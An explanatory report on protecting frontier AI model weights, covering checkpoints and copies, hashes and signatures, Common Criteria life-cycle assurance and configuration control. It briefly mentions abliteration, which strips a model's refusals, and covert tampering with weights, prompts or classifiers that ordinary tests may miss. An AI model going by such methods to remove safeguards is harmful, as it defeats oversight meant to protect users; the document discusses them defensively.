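# Certifying the Custody and Integrity of AI Model Weights

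## What are model weights, and what do custody and integrity mean for them?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, which its developer stores as computer files. Anyone with those files, the model's architecture, and suitable code and hardware can run the model. Altering the files changes how the model behaves. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) therefore have strong reasons to keep the files secret and unchanged. Governments and customers mostly have to rely on the developers' own assurances that they do so.

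One possible remedy is certification, in which an independent body examines how a developer protects the weights and issues a formal statement of the result. Makers of smartcards and other IT products already obtain such statements under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of these products. Part of that standard covers how a manufacturer develops, guards and delivers its product. Whether the approach could work for weights depends on what kind of object weights are, how many copies exist and what a developer would have to protect.

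### What the files contain

A large language model turns a user's text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights determine how strongly each input to a layer counts towards each output. They start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, measure the error in each prediction and shift the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights encode whatever the model can do, although no programmer wrote any of them.

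Running a trained model is cheap compared with training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone with the weights would also need the model's architecture, which is how its layers fit together, but RAND notes that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

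A developer can isolate model weights as discrete digital objects and keep them on secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with a developer's research know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The two are not fully separate, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

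The size of the files follows from simple multiplication. A model with one trillion parameters (the usual word for weights when counting them), stored at two bytes each, takes up

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes.

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has one trillion parameters. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) puts the version that uses one byte per parameter at about 1 terabyte. Storing a parameter in one byte means rounding it, which developers often do to save memory, with some loss of precision. RAND found that models rounded to four bits, or half a byte, per parameter still perform decently, so it advises defenders to assume that a thief would take the rounded version. For Kimi K2, that version would be half a terabyte, compared with two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, as LMSYS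 (2026) describes, comes in a roughly four-bit format. At half a byte each, its parameters need about 1.4 terabytes, less than Kimi K2 needs at two bytes each.

### Why one model exists in many copies

In practice, a developer needs many copies of the weights, not just a single master file, and most of those copies exist for good reasons.

The first copies of a model's weights appear in the training cluster, the group of linked machines that trains the model. The weights of a very large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so the cluster splits them into pieces, called shards, and spreads these across many chips. Training runs last weeks or months, and machines fail during them. To avoid starting again, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, the state of the weights at one moment of training. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on shrinking checkpoints, puts the typical interval between them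 at a few hundred training steps.

A checkpoint is usually much bigger than the finished model because resuming training also requires the training algorithm's intermediate values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 gigabytes per checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters. That is twelve bytes per parameter, four for the weight and eight for two running averages that the algorithm keeps for it. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would produce 12-terabyte checkpoints, each containing a full set of weights.

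One copy of each checkpoint is also not enough. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a failure-recovery system that replicates checkpoints and also writes them to remote storage, and tests it against a simulated power cut that took down all four machines in a rack at once. A checkpoint held only in those machines' memory would have been lost, so engineers have good reason to keep another copy elsewhere.

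Fine-tuning, which follows the main training run, is a shorter round of training that teaches the model, for example, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Each attempt produces a new set of weights. In one common method, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers on one group of machines while another group updates the weights according to how good the answers were. The second group must repeatedly send the updated weights back to the first. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that builds software for running models, reported moving all of Kimi K2 across 48 machines with eight chips each in 7.53 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, the model was the same size as the 2-terabyte example. Moonshot's own tool, *checkpoint engine*, takes about 20 seconds to update the model across thousands of chips. A complete copy of the model crossing the network inside such a cluster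 is therefore normal and not a sign of theft.

The developer's evaluators then load the weights to test the model, perhaps in a separate environment. Once the model goes into service, it runs on inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. A busy service runs many instances of the model side by side, and each instance needs the full weights. Moonshot's tool has a separate mode for sending them to instances that join later or restart. If the developer rents its machines, or sells the model through a cloud company, copies also sit on hardware that somebody else owns. RAND lists five environments that need protection:

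- training;
- research on trained models;
- the developer's internal use;
- the public service;
- installations where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

There are also backups. Even after a model is withdrawn from sale, its files remain until someone deletes every copy, and the model can still do everything it could before.

Some copies go untracked in the course of ordinary work. RAND grades protection on a scale from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL2, RAND still allows for untracked copies on the internal network, because researchers may copy weights to another server to work with them. At SL3 researchers can no longer do so freely, but RAND still accepts separate central copies for training, research and production. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, said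 in a talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*) that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, a practice she expected to fade.

### Custody and integrity

Custody means knowing and controlling where every usable copy of the weights is and who can read it. Usable copies include versions rounded to four bits, complete sets of shards, and encrypted copies whose keys are accessible.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the weights without authorisation. Developers change weights all the time, in training and fine-tuning, so integrity only makes sense relative to the version that the responsible people approved and released.

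A developer can lose either property while keeping the other. Suppose an employee steals the weights by copying all 2 terabytes to a server abroad. Every byte of the copy matches the original, which is still in place and works as before, so integrity is intact but the developer has lost custody. Now suppose an engineer who has permission to read the weights, but not to edit them, finds a way to alter some of the numbers on a production server. The developer still knows where every copy is and who can read it, so custody holds, but integrity is lost because users are now talking to a model that nobody approved.

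Security specialists usually add availability, which means authorised people can use the weights when they need them. Backups help with this but make custody harder, because each one is another copy to guard.

RAND's report, the most detailed public account of weight protection, covers only theft and copying and expressly excludes integrity and availability. Its security levels are therefore a guide to custody, and a developer that reached SL4 might still need more protection against tampering.

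### What a thief or a saboteur gains

When a model runs only on machines its developer controls, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

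Someone who steals the weights escapes all of this. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless", since users can bypass them. One technique, abliteration, alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 uploads. Many of these may derive from the same few originals, but the number suggests that the work is not hard. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would be in the same technical position as someone who had downloaded an open one. Thiergart states that a thief can remove the safety fine-tuning that a developer put in before release.

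Theft is also hard to undo. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Alper writes that few cases of stolen weights are known in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from autumn 2026 about letters from the US congressman Ro Khanna. Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. There may be few known thefts because few have happened, or because companies do not notice or report them, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

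A saboteur gains differently, because the victims keep using the model. Businesses build products on it, and developers increasingly use their own models to write code and do research. Thiergart worries in particular about rival states sabotaging each other's AI programmes. She thinks covert changes whose effects are small at first could waste a great deal of time and resources before anyone found them.

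Testing a model's behaviour is a weak defence against secret changes to it, since no test covers every possible request. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, found that their behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That finding concerns models as published, not secretly altered copies, but a saboteur would have even more reason to choose changes that ordinary tests miss. Checking whether the file itself has changed is far easier.

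### Hashes, signatures and encryption

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, makes that check possible. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces 256 bits, whether the file holds one page of text or 2 terabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer can record the hash of the approved weights and later compare it with the hash of any copy. RAND recommends a similar check for the software that guards the weights, which involves keeping a read-only, hashed reference copy, called a "gold image", and frequently comparing the running copies with it.

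Comparing the weights' hash with the recorded hash will not reveal tampering if an attacker has replaced both the weights and the record, because the hashes will still match. The developer can guard against this with a digital signature, made by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that value, so an attacker would also need the secret key to forge the record. However, a valid signature does not prove that the weights were sound when the developer signed them.

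Encryption supports custody by scrambling the file so that only someone with the right key can read it. RAND calls for 256-bit encryption in storage from SL2 upwards, with the keys in a dedicated management system. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to protect than 2 terabytes of weights. But the chips that run a model ordinarily need the weights in readable form, so a machine has to decrypt them at some point, and an attacker can target that point.

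None of these tools can count copies. A stolen file has the same hash and valid signature as the original, and a thief who decrypts the weights once can keep an unencrypted copy indefinitely.

### Measures, assurance, audits and certificates

An organization can have a security measure, such as encryption or a rule that several people must approve every new full copy of the weights, without knowing whether it works. For example, the approval rule may be official policy while an old administrator account still lets one person copy the weights without approval.

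Assurance means grounds for confidence that a security claim is true. For the approval rule, these might include the design of the approval system, its logs, and a test in which hired attackers tried to make a copy on their own and failed. An audit is one way to gather these grounds. An auditor examines the evidence against stated criteria and reports the findings. The auditor may work for the developer or for an outside firm, which affects how much others should trust the report.

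In a certificate, a certification body formally states, based on an evaluation, that a defined object met defined requirements. Its readers do not see most of the evidence, so they depend on the competence and independence of the people who did.

RAND's levels are mainly lists of measures. They include some ways of gaining assurance, such as a review and attempted break-in by an accredited third party from SL2 upward, but RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a developer announces that it has reached SL3, a customer still needs a reason to believe it. A certificate would provide that reason only for the object it names. For example, a certificate for one data centre's storage system would give no assurance about a checkpoint that a researcher had already copied to another server.

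## What do life-cycle assurance standards examine?

Outsiders can use a life-cycle assurance standard to judge how a developer makes, protects and delivers a product. The life-cycle class of the Common Criteria (ALC) is the most detailed example. Evaluators usually apply it when evaluating a particular product, but some certification bodies, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), also use it to certify development sites separately.

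### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

An evaluation begins with a sponsor, the organisation that requests and pays for it. The sponsor is usually the product's developer. For example, *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish evaluation company Combitech, shows that Kyocera sponsored the evaluation of two office printers it had developed. Combitech's laboratory did the evaluation.

The sponsor supplies a security target, the document that sets the terms of the evaluation. It describes the product, the threats the product should counter, and what the developer assumes about the product's surroundings, such as a locked server room. It also lists functional requirements, which cover what the product must do, such as checking passwords, and assurance requirements, which cover the evidence evaluators need before they accept that it does so. The life-cycle class is one source of assurance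 requirements.

Many sponsors start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. Kyocera, for example, used profiles for printers and copiers. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF) brings together people who write such profiles. Its *Liaison Statement* (2026) lists nine technical communities for products such as databases, network devices and encrypted drives. None is devoted to AI models, although the forum planned to discuss AI in April 2026 as a possible new area.

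The security target also defines the target of evaluation, which is the exact product and version to which the certificate will apply. This may be only part of the product that a customer buys. According to Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022), a product can appear in a catalogue of evaluated products even if evaluators did not examine all of it. A customer has to check the security target to find out which parts the evaluation covered.

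The laboratory evaluates the security target first, since a product could meet a badly written target and still be insecure. Its evaluators then check the product and the developer's evidence, which may include design documents and test results, against each assurance requirement. They can do this during or after development. The product passes only if it meets all the assurance requirements in the target.

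A certification body then reviews the laboratory's findings and, if it accepts them, issues the certificate. The Common Criteria do not cover this step, rules for certification schemes, or requirements for evaluators' competence, although a separate standard, ISO/IEC 19896-3, covers basic knowledge of the method. The value of a certificate therefore depends partly on the scheme under which it was issued.

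### The nine families of the life-cycle class

The Common Criteria's life-cycle class examines the developer's working practices, whereas most of the standard's assurance requirements concern the product itself, including its design, manuals, tests and resistance to attack. The official evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), defines the class's purpose as determining whether the developer's security procedures are adequate during development and maintenance. Poor control at those stages can leave vulnerabilities in the finished product.

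The class has nine families, each covering one topic. Many families contain several components, numbered from least to most demanding. Sponsors can pick components individually, but most use one of seven packages, the evaluation assurance levels EAL1 to EAL7. These packages combine components from several classes.

The table shows the life-cycle components at EAL4 and EAL6, as set out in Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022). CM stands for configuration management, which means identifying every part of a product and controlling and recording changes to it.

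| Family | What evaluators look at | At EAL4 | At EAL6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM capabilities (ALC_CMC) | How the developer identifies items and prevents unauthorised changes | 4: production support, acceptance procedures and automation | 5: advanced support |
| CM scope (ALC_CMS) | Which items the developer keeps under that control | 4: includes problem tracking | 5: also includes development tools |
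| Delivery (ALC_DEL) | How the developer gets the product to the customer unmodified | 1: delivery procedures | 1: the same |
| Development security (ALC_DVS) | How the developer protects the product and its design from tampering and disclosure | 1: identification of security measures | 2: sufficiency of security measures |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | How the developer tracks and corrects security flaws and informs users | Optional addition | Optional addition |
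| Life-cycle definition (ALC_LCD) | Which stages and controls the developer's work follows | 1: developer-defined model | 1: the same |
| Development artifacts (ALC_TDA) | Whether records from development show what went into the product | Optional addition | Optional addition |
| Tools and techniques (ALC_TAT) | Whether the developer uses well-defined tools and follows coding standards | 1: well-defined tools | 3: compliance with standards in all parts |
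| Composition (ALC_COMP) | Whether a developer has correctly built its product on another evaluated component | Only for composite products | Only for composite products |

Sponsors often add flaw remediation or development artifacts to an assurance level. For example, Combitech's list includes Kyocera's two printers twice, at EAL2 under one protection profile and at EAL1 under another. Kyocera added the second component of flaw remediation both times.

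Composition applies to products built in layers. In a smartcard, for example, one company may make the chip and another its software. An evaluator of the card can reuse the chip's evaluation results, but also needs to know that the software company integrated the two parts properly. A model running on a cloud company's servers has a similar structure, since the weights, software and hardware may all come from different organisations.

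The class covers confidentiality as a way to prevent later attacks on the product in use. Under the manual, development security is meant to stop people from deliberately introducing vulnerabilities and from obtaining the design, which could make existing vulnerabilities easier to exploit. For weights, the theft itself matters most, because a thief who obtains them already has a working model and needs no later attack. The manual mentions disclosure of the product as well as its design, so evaluators could apply the family to weights. They would need to judge whether development security prevents theft as well as whether it keeps the customer's copy safe.

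### Defining the life cycle

Under the first component of life-cycle definition, the developer writes down a life-cycle model, which describes the stages the product goes through and the procedures, tools and techniques staff use at each stage. The standard does not prescribe a particular model, so a company can keep its existing way of working if evaluators accept that it gives enough control over development and maintenance.

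A life-cycle model for AI weights might cover training, checkpoints, fine-tuning, testing, release and withdrawal from service. It would specify who can approve a checkpoint for release, which tests must come first and when staff must delete intermediate copies. Withdrawal matters more than it does for most software, because withdrawn weights still work. If the life-cycle model stopped at release, evaluators could find every stage satisfactory without checking backups or retired versions.

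The second component calls for a measurable model, in which the developer also tracks figures such as the number of defects per thousand lines of code. The manual's rationale is that measurement can remove ambiguity about how development is progressing. Of the seven levels, only EAL7 includes this component. For weights, more useful figures might be how many copies staff find outside approved locations, or the time between the end of a test and the deletion of the copy it used.

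### How the demands rise with the assurance level

At EAL1, evaluators mainly check that the product and the evaluation documents have unique identifiers, which they can do without the developer's help. EAL2 requires the developer's cooperation, a working configuration management system and delivery procedures. EAL3 adds development security, a life-cycle model and controls on who can change configuration items. EAL4 adds well-defined tools and some automation.

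At EAL5, the developer must also bring its development tools under configuration management. EAL6 requires more complete automation. At EAL4, the developer must identify the measures that protect its development environment, and at EAL6 it must also justify that they are sufficient. EAL7's life-cycle requirements differ from EAL6's only in requiring a measurable life-cycle model.

Part 5 describes EAL4 as the highest level that developers are likely to find economical for an existing product line. It recommends EAL6 for high-risk situations where the assets are valuable enough to justify the extra cost. Frontier weights seem to fit that description, but EAL6 also requires a modular, layered and simple design for the product's security functions, and a formal model of selected security policies. A developer could perhaps meet these requirements for a small system that guards weights, but could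 hardly meet them for the weights themselves, since they are produced by training and nobody designs them.

A developer cannot avoid this by claiming EAL6 without the design requirements, because the standard does not recognise a level with components removed. However, sponsors may add components to a lower level if they justify doing so. A sponsor could therefore choose a modest level and add the stronger component for development security. Unless a protection profile rules out additions, this would direct most of the effort towards the developer's environment, where most copies of the weights are.

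The levels also differ in how strong an attacker the product must resist in the laboratory's penetration tests. Part 5 sets this at "basic" for EAL2 and EAL3, "enhanced-basic" for EAL4, "moderate" for EAL5 and "high" for EAL6 and EAL7. Because these grades apply to attacks on the product, they do not show that the developer's offices or network could withstand the same attacker. A customer therefore cannot translate an EAL into one of RAND's security levels, which rate the protection around the weights.

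### What evaluators do

The manual breaks each requirement into numbered tasks. The evaluator must "check" some things, which means making a simple comparison, and "examine" others, which requires expert judgement. For example, the evaluator may check the version number that a program displays at start-up against the one in the security target. This confirms that the laboratory is evaluating the right product, and a customer can later make the same comparison.

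Much of the evaluators' work is reading documents. For configuration management at the third component, which EAL3 uses, they read the developer's plan for controlling changes. They look for details such as who can change which items, how staff decide a change is necessary, and what happens if two people edit the same item at once. They also check that the plan specifies what should be recorded for each change, such as a description, the date and the name of the person responsible.

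Evaluators then look for evidence that staff follow the plan. They can try to bypass the access controls themselves or watch a demonstration. They also sample records of each kind of operation, including creating, modifying and deleting items, and compare them with the written procedure. They can interview development staff to learn how people use the system in practice. Under the manual, interviews supplement the documents, and evaluators can skip them if the documents are enough. For development security, evaluators normally also visit the developer's sites to check whether the documented physical and organisational measures are in place.

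Sampling makes a large evaluation practical. The manual notes that a list of 10,000 source code modules calls for a different sampling strategy from a list of five. It tells evaluators to focus on whether the system works correctly rather than on finding every minor error.

This is reasonable for most software, where one badly completed change form rarely does much harm, but it is a weaker test of custody. Suppose that exactly one of 10,000 records shows an improper copy of the weights, and an evaluator picks 100 records at random. The chance of finding it is

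100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%.

Sampling records cannot reveal a copy of the weights if the person who made it left no record. Sampling can show that a developer usually follows its procedures, but a single exception is enough for the developer to lose custody.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to the version and configuration in the security target, and to the threats listed there. It also relies on the target's assumptions. If the developer assumes that customers keep the product in a locked room, evaluators do not go round checking customers' locks. Part 1 of the Common Criteria therefore advises owners of the assets at risk to confirm that:

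- the security problem in the target matches their own;
- their surroundings meet the target's assumptions, or can be made to;
- they follow the developer's guidance when they install, configure and operate the product.

If any of these conditions fails, the owner cannot rely on the corresponding assurance. Even if all of them hold, the result does not guarantee that the product suits a particular use. *Common Criteria*, from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, treats certification as one part of a risk assessment, alongside matters such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

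A certificate can also become outdated. Part 1 accepts that people will probably discover new vulnerabilities once a product is in operation. If the developer corrects the product, the old result may no longer be valid, and the product must be re-evaluated to keep the assurance. This would be awkward for a developer that fine-tunes its model every few weeks. Even if its procedures stayed the same, each release would contain different weights, so a certificate that named the previous version would not cover it.

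A pass in the life-cycle class means that evaluators found the developer's procedures adequate and saw evidence that staff followed them. It does not guarantee that staff will keep following them, and it does not rule out an earlier theft that left no trace in the evidence.

### From separate classes to the 2026 edition

In the versions of the Common Criteria that evaluators used in the early 2000s, configuration management had its own class, ACM, and delivery shared another, ADO, with installation and start-up. The life-cycle class covered only development security, flaw remediation, life-cycle definition and tools. Version 3.1, published in 2006, moved configuration management and delivery into the life-cycle class, and installation into the class on guidance documents.

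CC:2022, the first major revision since 2017, added development artifacts and composition to the life-cycle class. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by an evaluation laboratory, says the artifacts are used to determine whether the development process can be trusted. This addition made the class more relevant to weights, because a developer would need similar evidence to show how it produced a particular set of files.

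The 2022 text proved difficult to use. In March 2026 the official Common Criteria portal offered it with 263 pages of corrections that evaluators had to apply, and CCUF complained that these made evaluations considerably more complex. For example, Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) corrects the definition of requirements that users write themselves, which refers to the form of functional requirements but omits assurance requirements.

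The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2026), has published a new edition of the part that contains the life-cycle class, ISO/IEC 15408-3:2026, dated May 2026. This fifth edition replaces the one from 2022. The foreword lists the main changes as revised terminology and the addition of one missing requirement in the class on product design. The contents list still shows the same nine life-cycle families. ISO (2026) also published a new edition of the part on assurance levels on 28 April.

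Evaluators do not switch to a new edition as soon as it is published. Common Criteria's *Transition Policy to CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2023) gave developers, laboratories and certification bodies time to move from version 3.1 to the previous edition. Combitech's entries for the Kyocera printers, which have 2026 certificate numbers, still refer to CC:2022. Users were also still learning the new text in autumn 2026, when CCUF had a session on its changes scheduled for 28 September. Anyone comparing certificates should therefore check which edition each one names.

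Bigger changes may come in a later revision. The working group responsible for the standard is studying whether the concept of a target of evaluation, which it associates with an IT product on the customer's premises, suits cloud services and AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) raises the possibility of redefining the term. In March 2026, the group extended the study by six months. The group also has projects on evaluating AI functions (ISO/IEC 26160) and on rating attacks against image recognition, but its descriptions of them do not mention custody of weights.

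### Control catalogues and secure-development frameworks

Two other kinds of standard, control catalogues and secure-development frameworks, partly overlap with life-cycle assurance. A control catalogue lists security measures for an organisation to choose from. The best known is SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has 20 families of controls covering subjects such as access, personnel, physical protection and configuration management. It applies to whole organisations and information systems, so a developer could use it for an entire training cluster and every checkpoint there without first defining a product. NIST also publishes procedures for assessing the controls, but an assessment does not in itself lead to a product certificate. A secure-development framework describes good practice in building software. NIST's SP 800-218A adapts such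 a framework to generative AI and explicitly includes protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification. It addresses weights more directly than the Common Criteria, but has no assurance levels and does not require an independent laboratory to check the developer's claims. A developer could reasonably use a catalogue to select its security measures and the framework to organise its training and release process, but outsiders would still need an independent party to examine the evidence.

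## How can model weights be put under configuration control?

Software companies mostly apply configuration management to source code, which people write and can read. Weights are harder to control this way because they are much larger, nobody can tell what a change means by reading it, and a program rewrites them at every training step. Most of the requirements in the life-cycle class still apply to weights, but some need a new interpretation.

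### A unique reference for 2 terabytes

From the second component of CM capabilities upwards, evaluators examine how the developer identifies each configuration item, including superseded versions. A software product's unique reference is often a name and a version number. This would be a weak reference for weights, because somebody could swap the files without changing the name. A reference calculated from the files themselves avoids this problem.

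Suppose a developer splits a 2-terabyte model into 400 shards of 5 gigabytes each. It can produce a reference in three steps:

1. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of each shard. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so all 400 take up 12,800 bytes.
2. Write a manifest, which lists the name, size and hash of every file in the model.
3. Calculate the hash of the manifest. These 32 bytes are the model's reference.

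To check a copy, an engineer hashes its shards, compares the results with the manifest, and compares the manifest's own hash with the reference on record. A machine that reads and hashes 2 gigabytes per second would take about 17 minutes to process the whole model. A hundred such machines sharing the work would take ten seconds.

If one of the model's 16 trillion bits flips in shard 217, that shard's hash changes completely and the other 399 hashes stay the same. A manifest made from the altered copy would differ in one line, which is enough to give the model a completely different reference. The engineer can see which shard is wrong and replace only that 5-gigabyte shard instead of the whole 2-terabyte model. However, the engineer cannot tell from the hashes which bit changed, or whether a faulty disk or an attacker changed it.

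The software that loads the model must also reject files that are not in the manifest. Otherwise, an attacker could change the model's behaviour by adding a file, without altering any of the listed ones. The developer needs to protect the recorded reference too, for example with a digital signature.

Security guidance already recommends parts of configuration control. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes a central inventory of models in production and regular integrity checks with hashes and signatures. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to release hashes of any model components they make available to others. ETSI (2026) has since published a European Standard that builds on it.

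### Versions and derivatives

A manifest's hash identifies a particular set of files. If the developer splits the same model into 800 shards instead of 400, the hash changes even though every weight is the same. Converting the model to another file format has the same effect. Rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model changes the values themselves.

Each of these versions needs its own reference, because test results for one may not hold for another. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, covers this in its chapter *Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*. According to a Japanese edition of the chapter, developers should repeat the safety tests on a compressed model before putting it into service, and link the results to that version's identifier or hash.

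An evaluator cannot tell from two hashes that one model derives from another, so the developer has to record the relationship. A useful record would include the parent model's reference, the conversion tool and its version, and the settings. If the tool produces identical output every time, an evaluator can rerun it on the parent and compare the hashes.

Hashes are also of limited use against thieves, because any change to a file changes its hash. A developer could search other people's servers for known hashes, but would find only exact copies. The search would miss any file in which the thief had rounded the weights or changed even a single bit.

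### What else belongs on the configuration list

CM scope determines what the developer must put on its configuration list. Its first component covers only the product and the evidence for the evaluation. The second adds the parts that make up the product, and the third adds its "implementation representation". The fourth adds reports of security flaws and what the developer did about them. The fifth adds development tools, with their versions and settings.

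The third component is difficult to apply to weights. The Common Criteria define the implementation representation as the least abstract form of the product's security functions, from which the developer can create those functions without further design. Source code is the standard's example for software. For a model, evaluators could choose the weights themselves, since no design work remains after training, but the list would then identify the finished files and not what went into them. Evaluators could instead treat the training code and data as the equivalent of source code. The list would then give customers more information, but the developer would have to control far more material.

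A company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model may not have the original training code or data. *Scheme Note 30 CM of Third Party Components*, from Sweden's certification body CSEC, deals with a similar problem in software. If developers cannot see an outside component's source code, the note lets them list the component in the form they use, such as a library file. They must still control whatever they write or modify themselves. By analogy, the company could list the original model as a set of files with a hash and keep full records of its own fine-tuning.

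The weights also depend on other items, each of which can change what users experience:

| Item | What it does | What could happen if someone changed only this item |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered tokens the model works with | The model receives the wrong tokens and produces nonsense |
| Architecture code | Defines how the layers fit together | The same weights produce different results |
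| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights to the model | The model loses some of its safety training, although the main files are unchanged |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | The model follows different rules |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers, often using separate models | Harmful requests get through |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and runs the model | The software alters answers or copies the weights elsewhere |

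A certificate that named only the weights would not identify the whole system people use. A developer could rewrite the system prompt and switch off a classifier in an afternoon, and the weights' reference would stay the same. The developer could instead write a second manifest that lists the weights' reference alongside hashes of the other components, such as the prompt and classifiers. Its hash would change with every edit to the prompt, so a certificate for the system would go out of date much sooner than one for the weights, though users would learn more from it.

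People who use a model over the internet have no files to hash. The OWASP chapter advises organisations to log the exact model identifier that the provider returns with its answers, or to note that it returned none. At the strictest of its three levels, it advises them to block the model or require explicit approval if the provider does not reveal enough to identify it. The identifier, however, is only the provider's statement of which model it ran.

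### Change control during training

The third and higher components of CM capabilities require the developer's system to allow only authorised changes to configuration items, and the fourth and higher require it to enforce this automatically. Developers cannot follow this rule literally during training, because the algorithm changes the weights at every step and nobody could approve each change.

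A more workable approach is to authorise the training run as a whole, including its code, data and settings. Each checkpoint then becomes a new configuration item, which nobody may alter once the cluster has written it. Storage that blocks overwriting can enforce this. A run of 100,000 steps that saves a 12-terabyte checkpoint every 500 steps would produce 200 checkpoints, or 2.4 petabytes. Most of these will never leave the cluster, so recording each one's hash, location and deletion may be enough.

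The developer can reserve closer review for acceptance, the point at which it takes an item into the product. The Common Criteria manual lists three situations that acceptance procedures should cover, and all of them arise with weights:

- an item enters the system for the first time, such as an open-weight model from another company;
- an item moves to the next stage, such as a checkpoint that goes on to fine-tuning or release;
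- an item arrives from another site, where staff can compare its hash with the sender's.

At the fifth component, the person who accepts an item must not be the person who developed it. For weights, this could mean that whoever launched a training run cannot approve its result. The separation helps, but the reviewer cannot read a change to weights line by line, as a software reviewer can with source code. Successive checkpoints may differ in nearly every number, and people cannot interpret the differences. The reviewer has to rely on test results and records of how the cluster produced the weights. Because tests can miss deliberate changes, acceptance gives weaker assurance for weights than for code.

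The fourth component also requires automated support for production, the steps that turn the source form into the product. In software, a build tool compiles the code. At the fifth component, evaluators check that these steps would produce the product they tested. For a small program, they can repeat the steps themselves. Repeating the training of a frontier model would cost far too much, but evaluators could repeat the steps between the approved checkpoint and the files in service, such as rounding the weights and splitting them into shards. For more complicated products, the manual lets evaluators watch production on a site visit or, failing that, rely on documents.

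The fifth component adds an automatic audit trail that shows who made each change and when. The OWASP chapter goes further and calls for records that nobody can alter, which include the state before and after each change, the model's identifier and the services that use the model. ETSI also recommends logging changes to system prompts. Without such logs, a developer might know which weights it ran last month but not which system prompts it used with them.

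The fifth component also requires an automatic way to find every item that a change affects. For a model family, the developer would need to record which fine-tuned versions, rounded versions and adapters came from which parent. If it discovered that someone had tampered with a parent, it could then withdraw everything derived from it. If only an engineer's memory linked these items to their parent, some of the affected ones would probably stay in service.

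A developer that releases a new version every four weeks, in four formats, has 52 new sets of files to control each year. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating security testing, but does not define "major". A system prompt can noticeably change a model's behaviour, so a developer could not safely assume that only new weights count as a major update.

When a release goes wrong, the developer may need to return to the previous version. The OWASP chapter recommends restoring the weights, settings, adapters and safety models together, since old weights may not work properly with a new tokenizer. The developer therefore has to keep old versions available, which leaves it with more usable copies to guard.

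Configuration management does little about those copies because its central rule concerns changes, and copying a file does not change it. The manual asks evaluators to check that access controls prevent unauthorised access to configuration items, and an evaluator could take that to include reading and copying. But the configuration list has one entry per item, whether the model runs on one server or 500. A developer could pass every check on its list and still not know where all the copies are, so it would need a separate custody register.

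### Inventories in practice

The AI bill of materials is the nearest thing to a public configuration list for AI. It is a machine-readable record of the models, datasets and software in a system, and it extends the software bill of materials, which many companies use to track the components in their programs.

The two dominant formats for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) are the Linux Foundation's SPDX and its main alternative, OWASP's CycloneDX. Organisations tend to choose SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors helped extend SPDX to cover AI. They considered 103 possible fields and settled on 36, because they preferred a short list that projects would fill in. The result came out in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0.

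Both formats can include the kind of reference described above. For example, *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) extends CycloneDX with a field for the SHA-256 hash of the model file.

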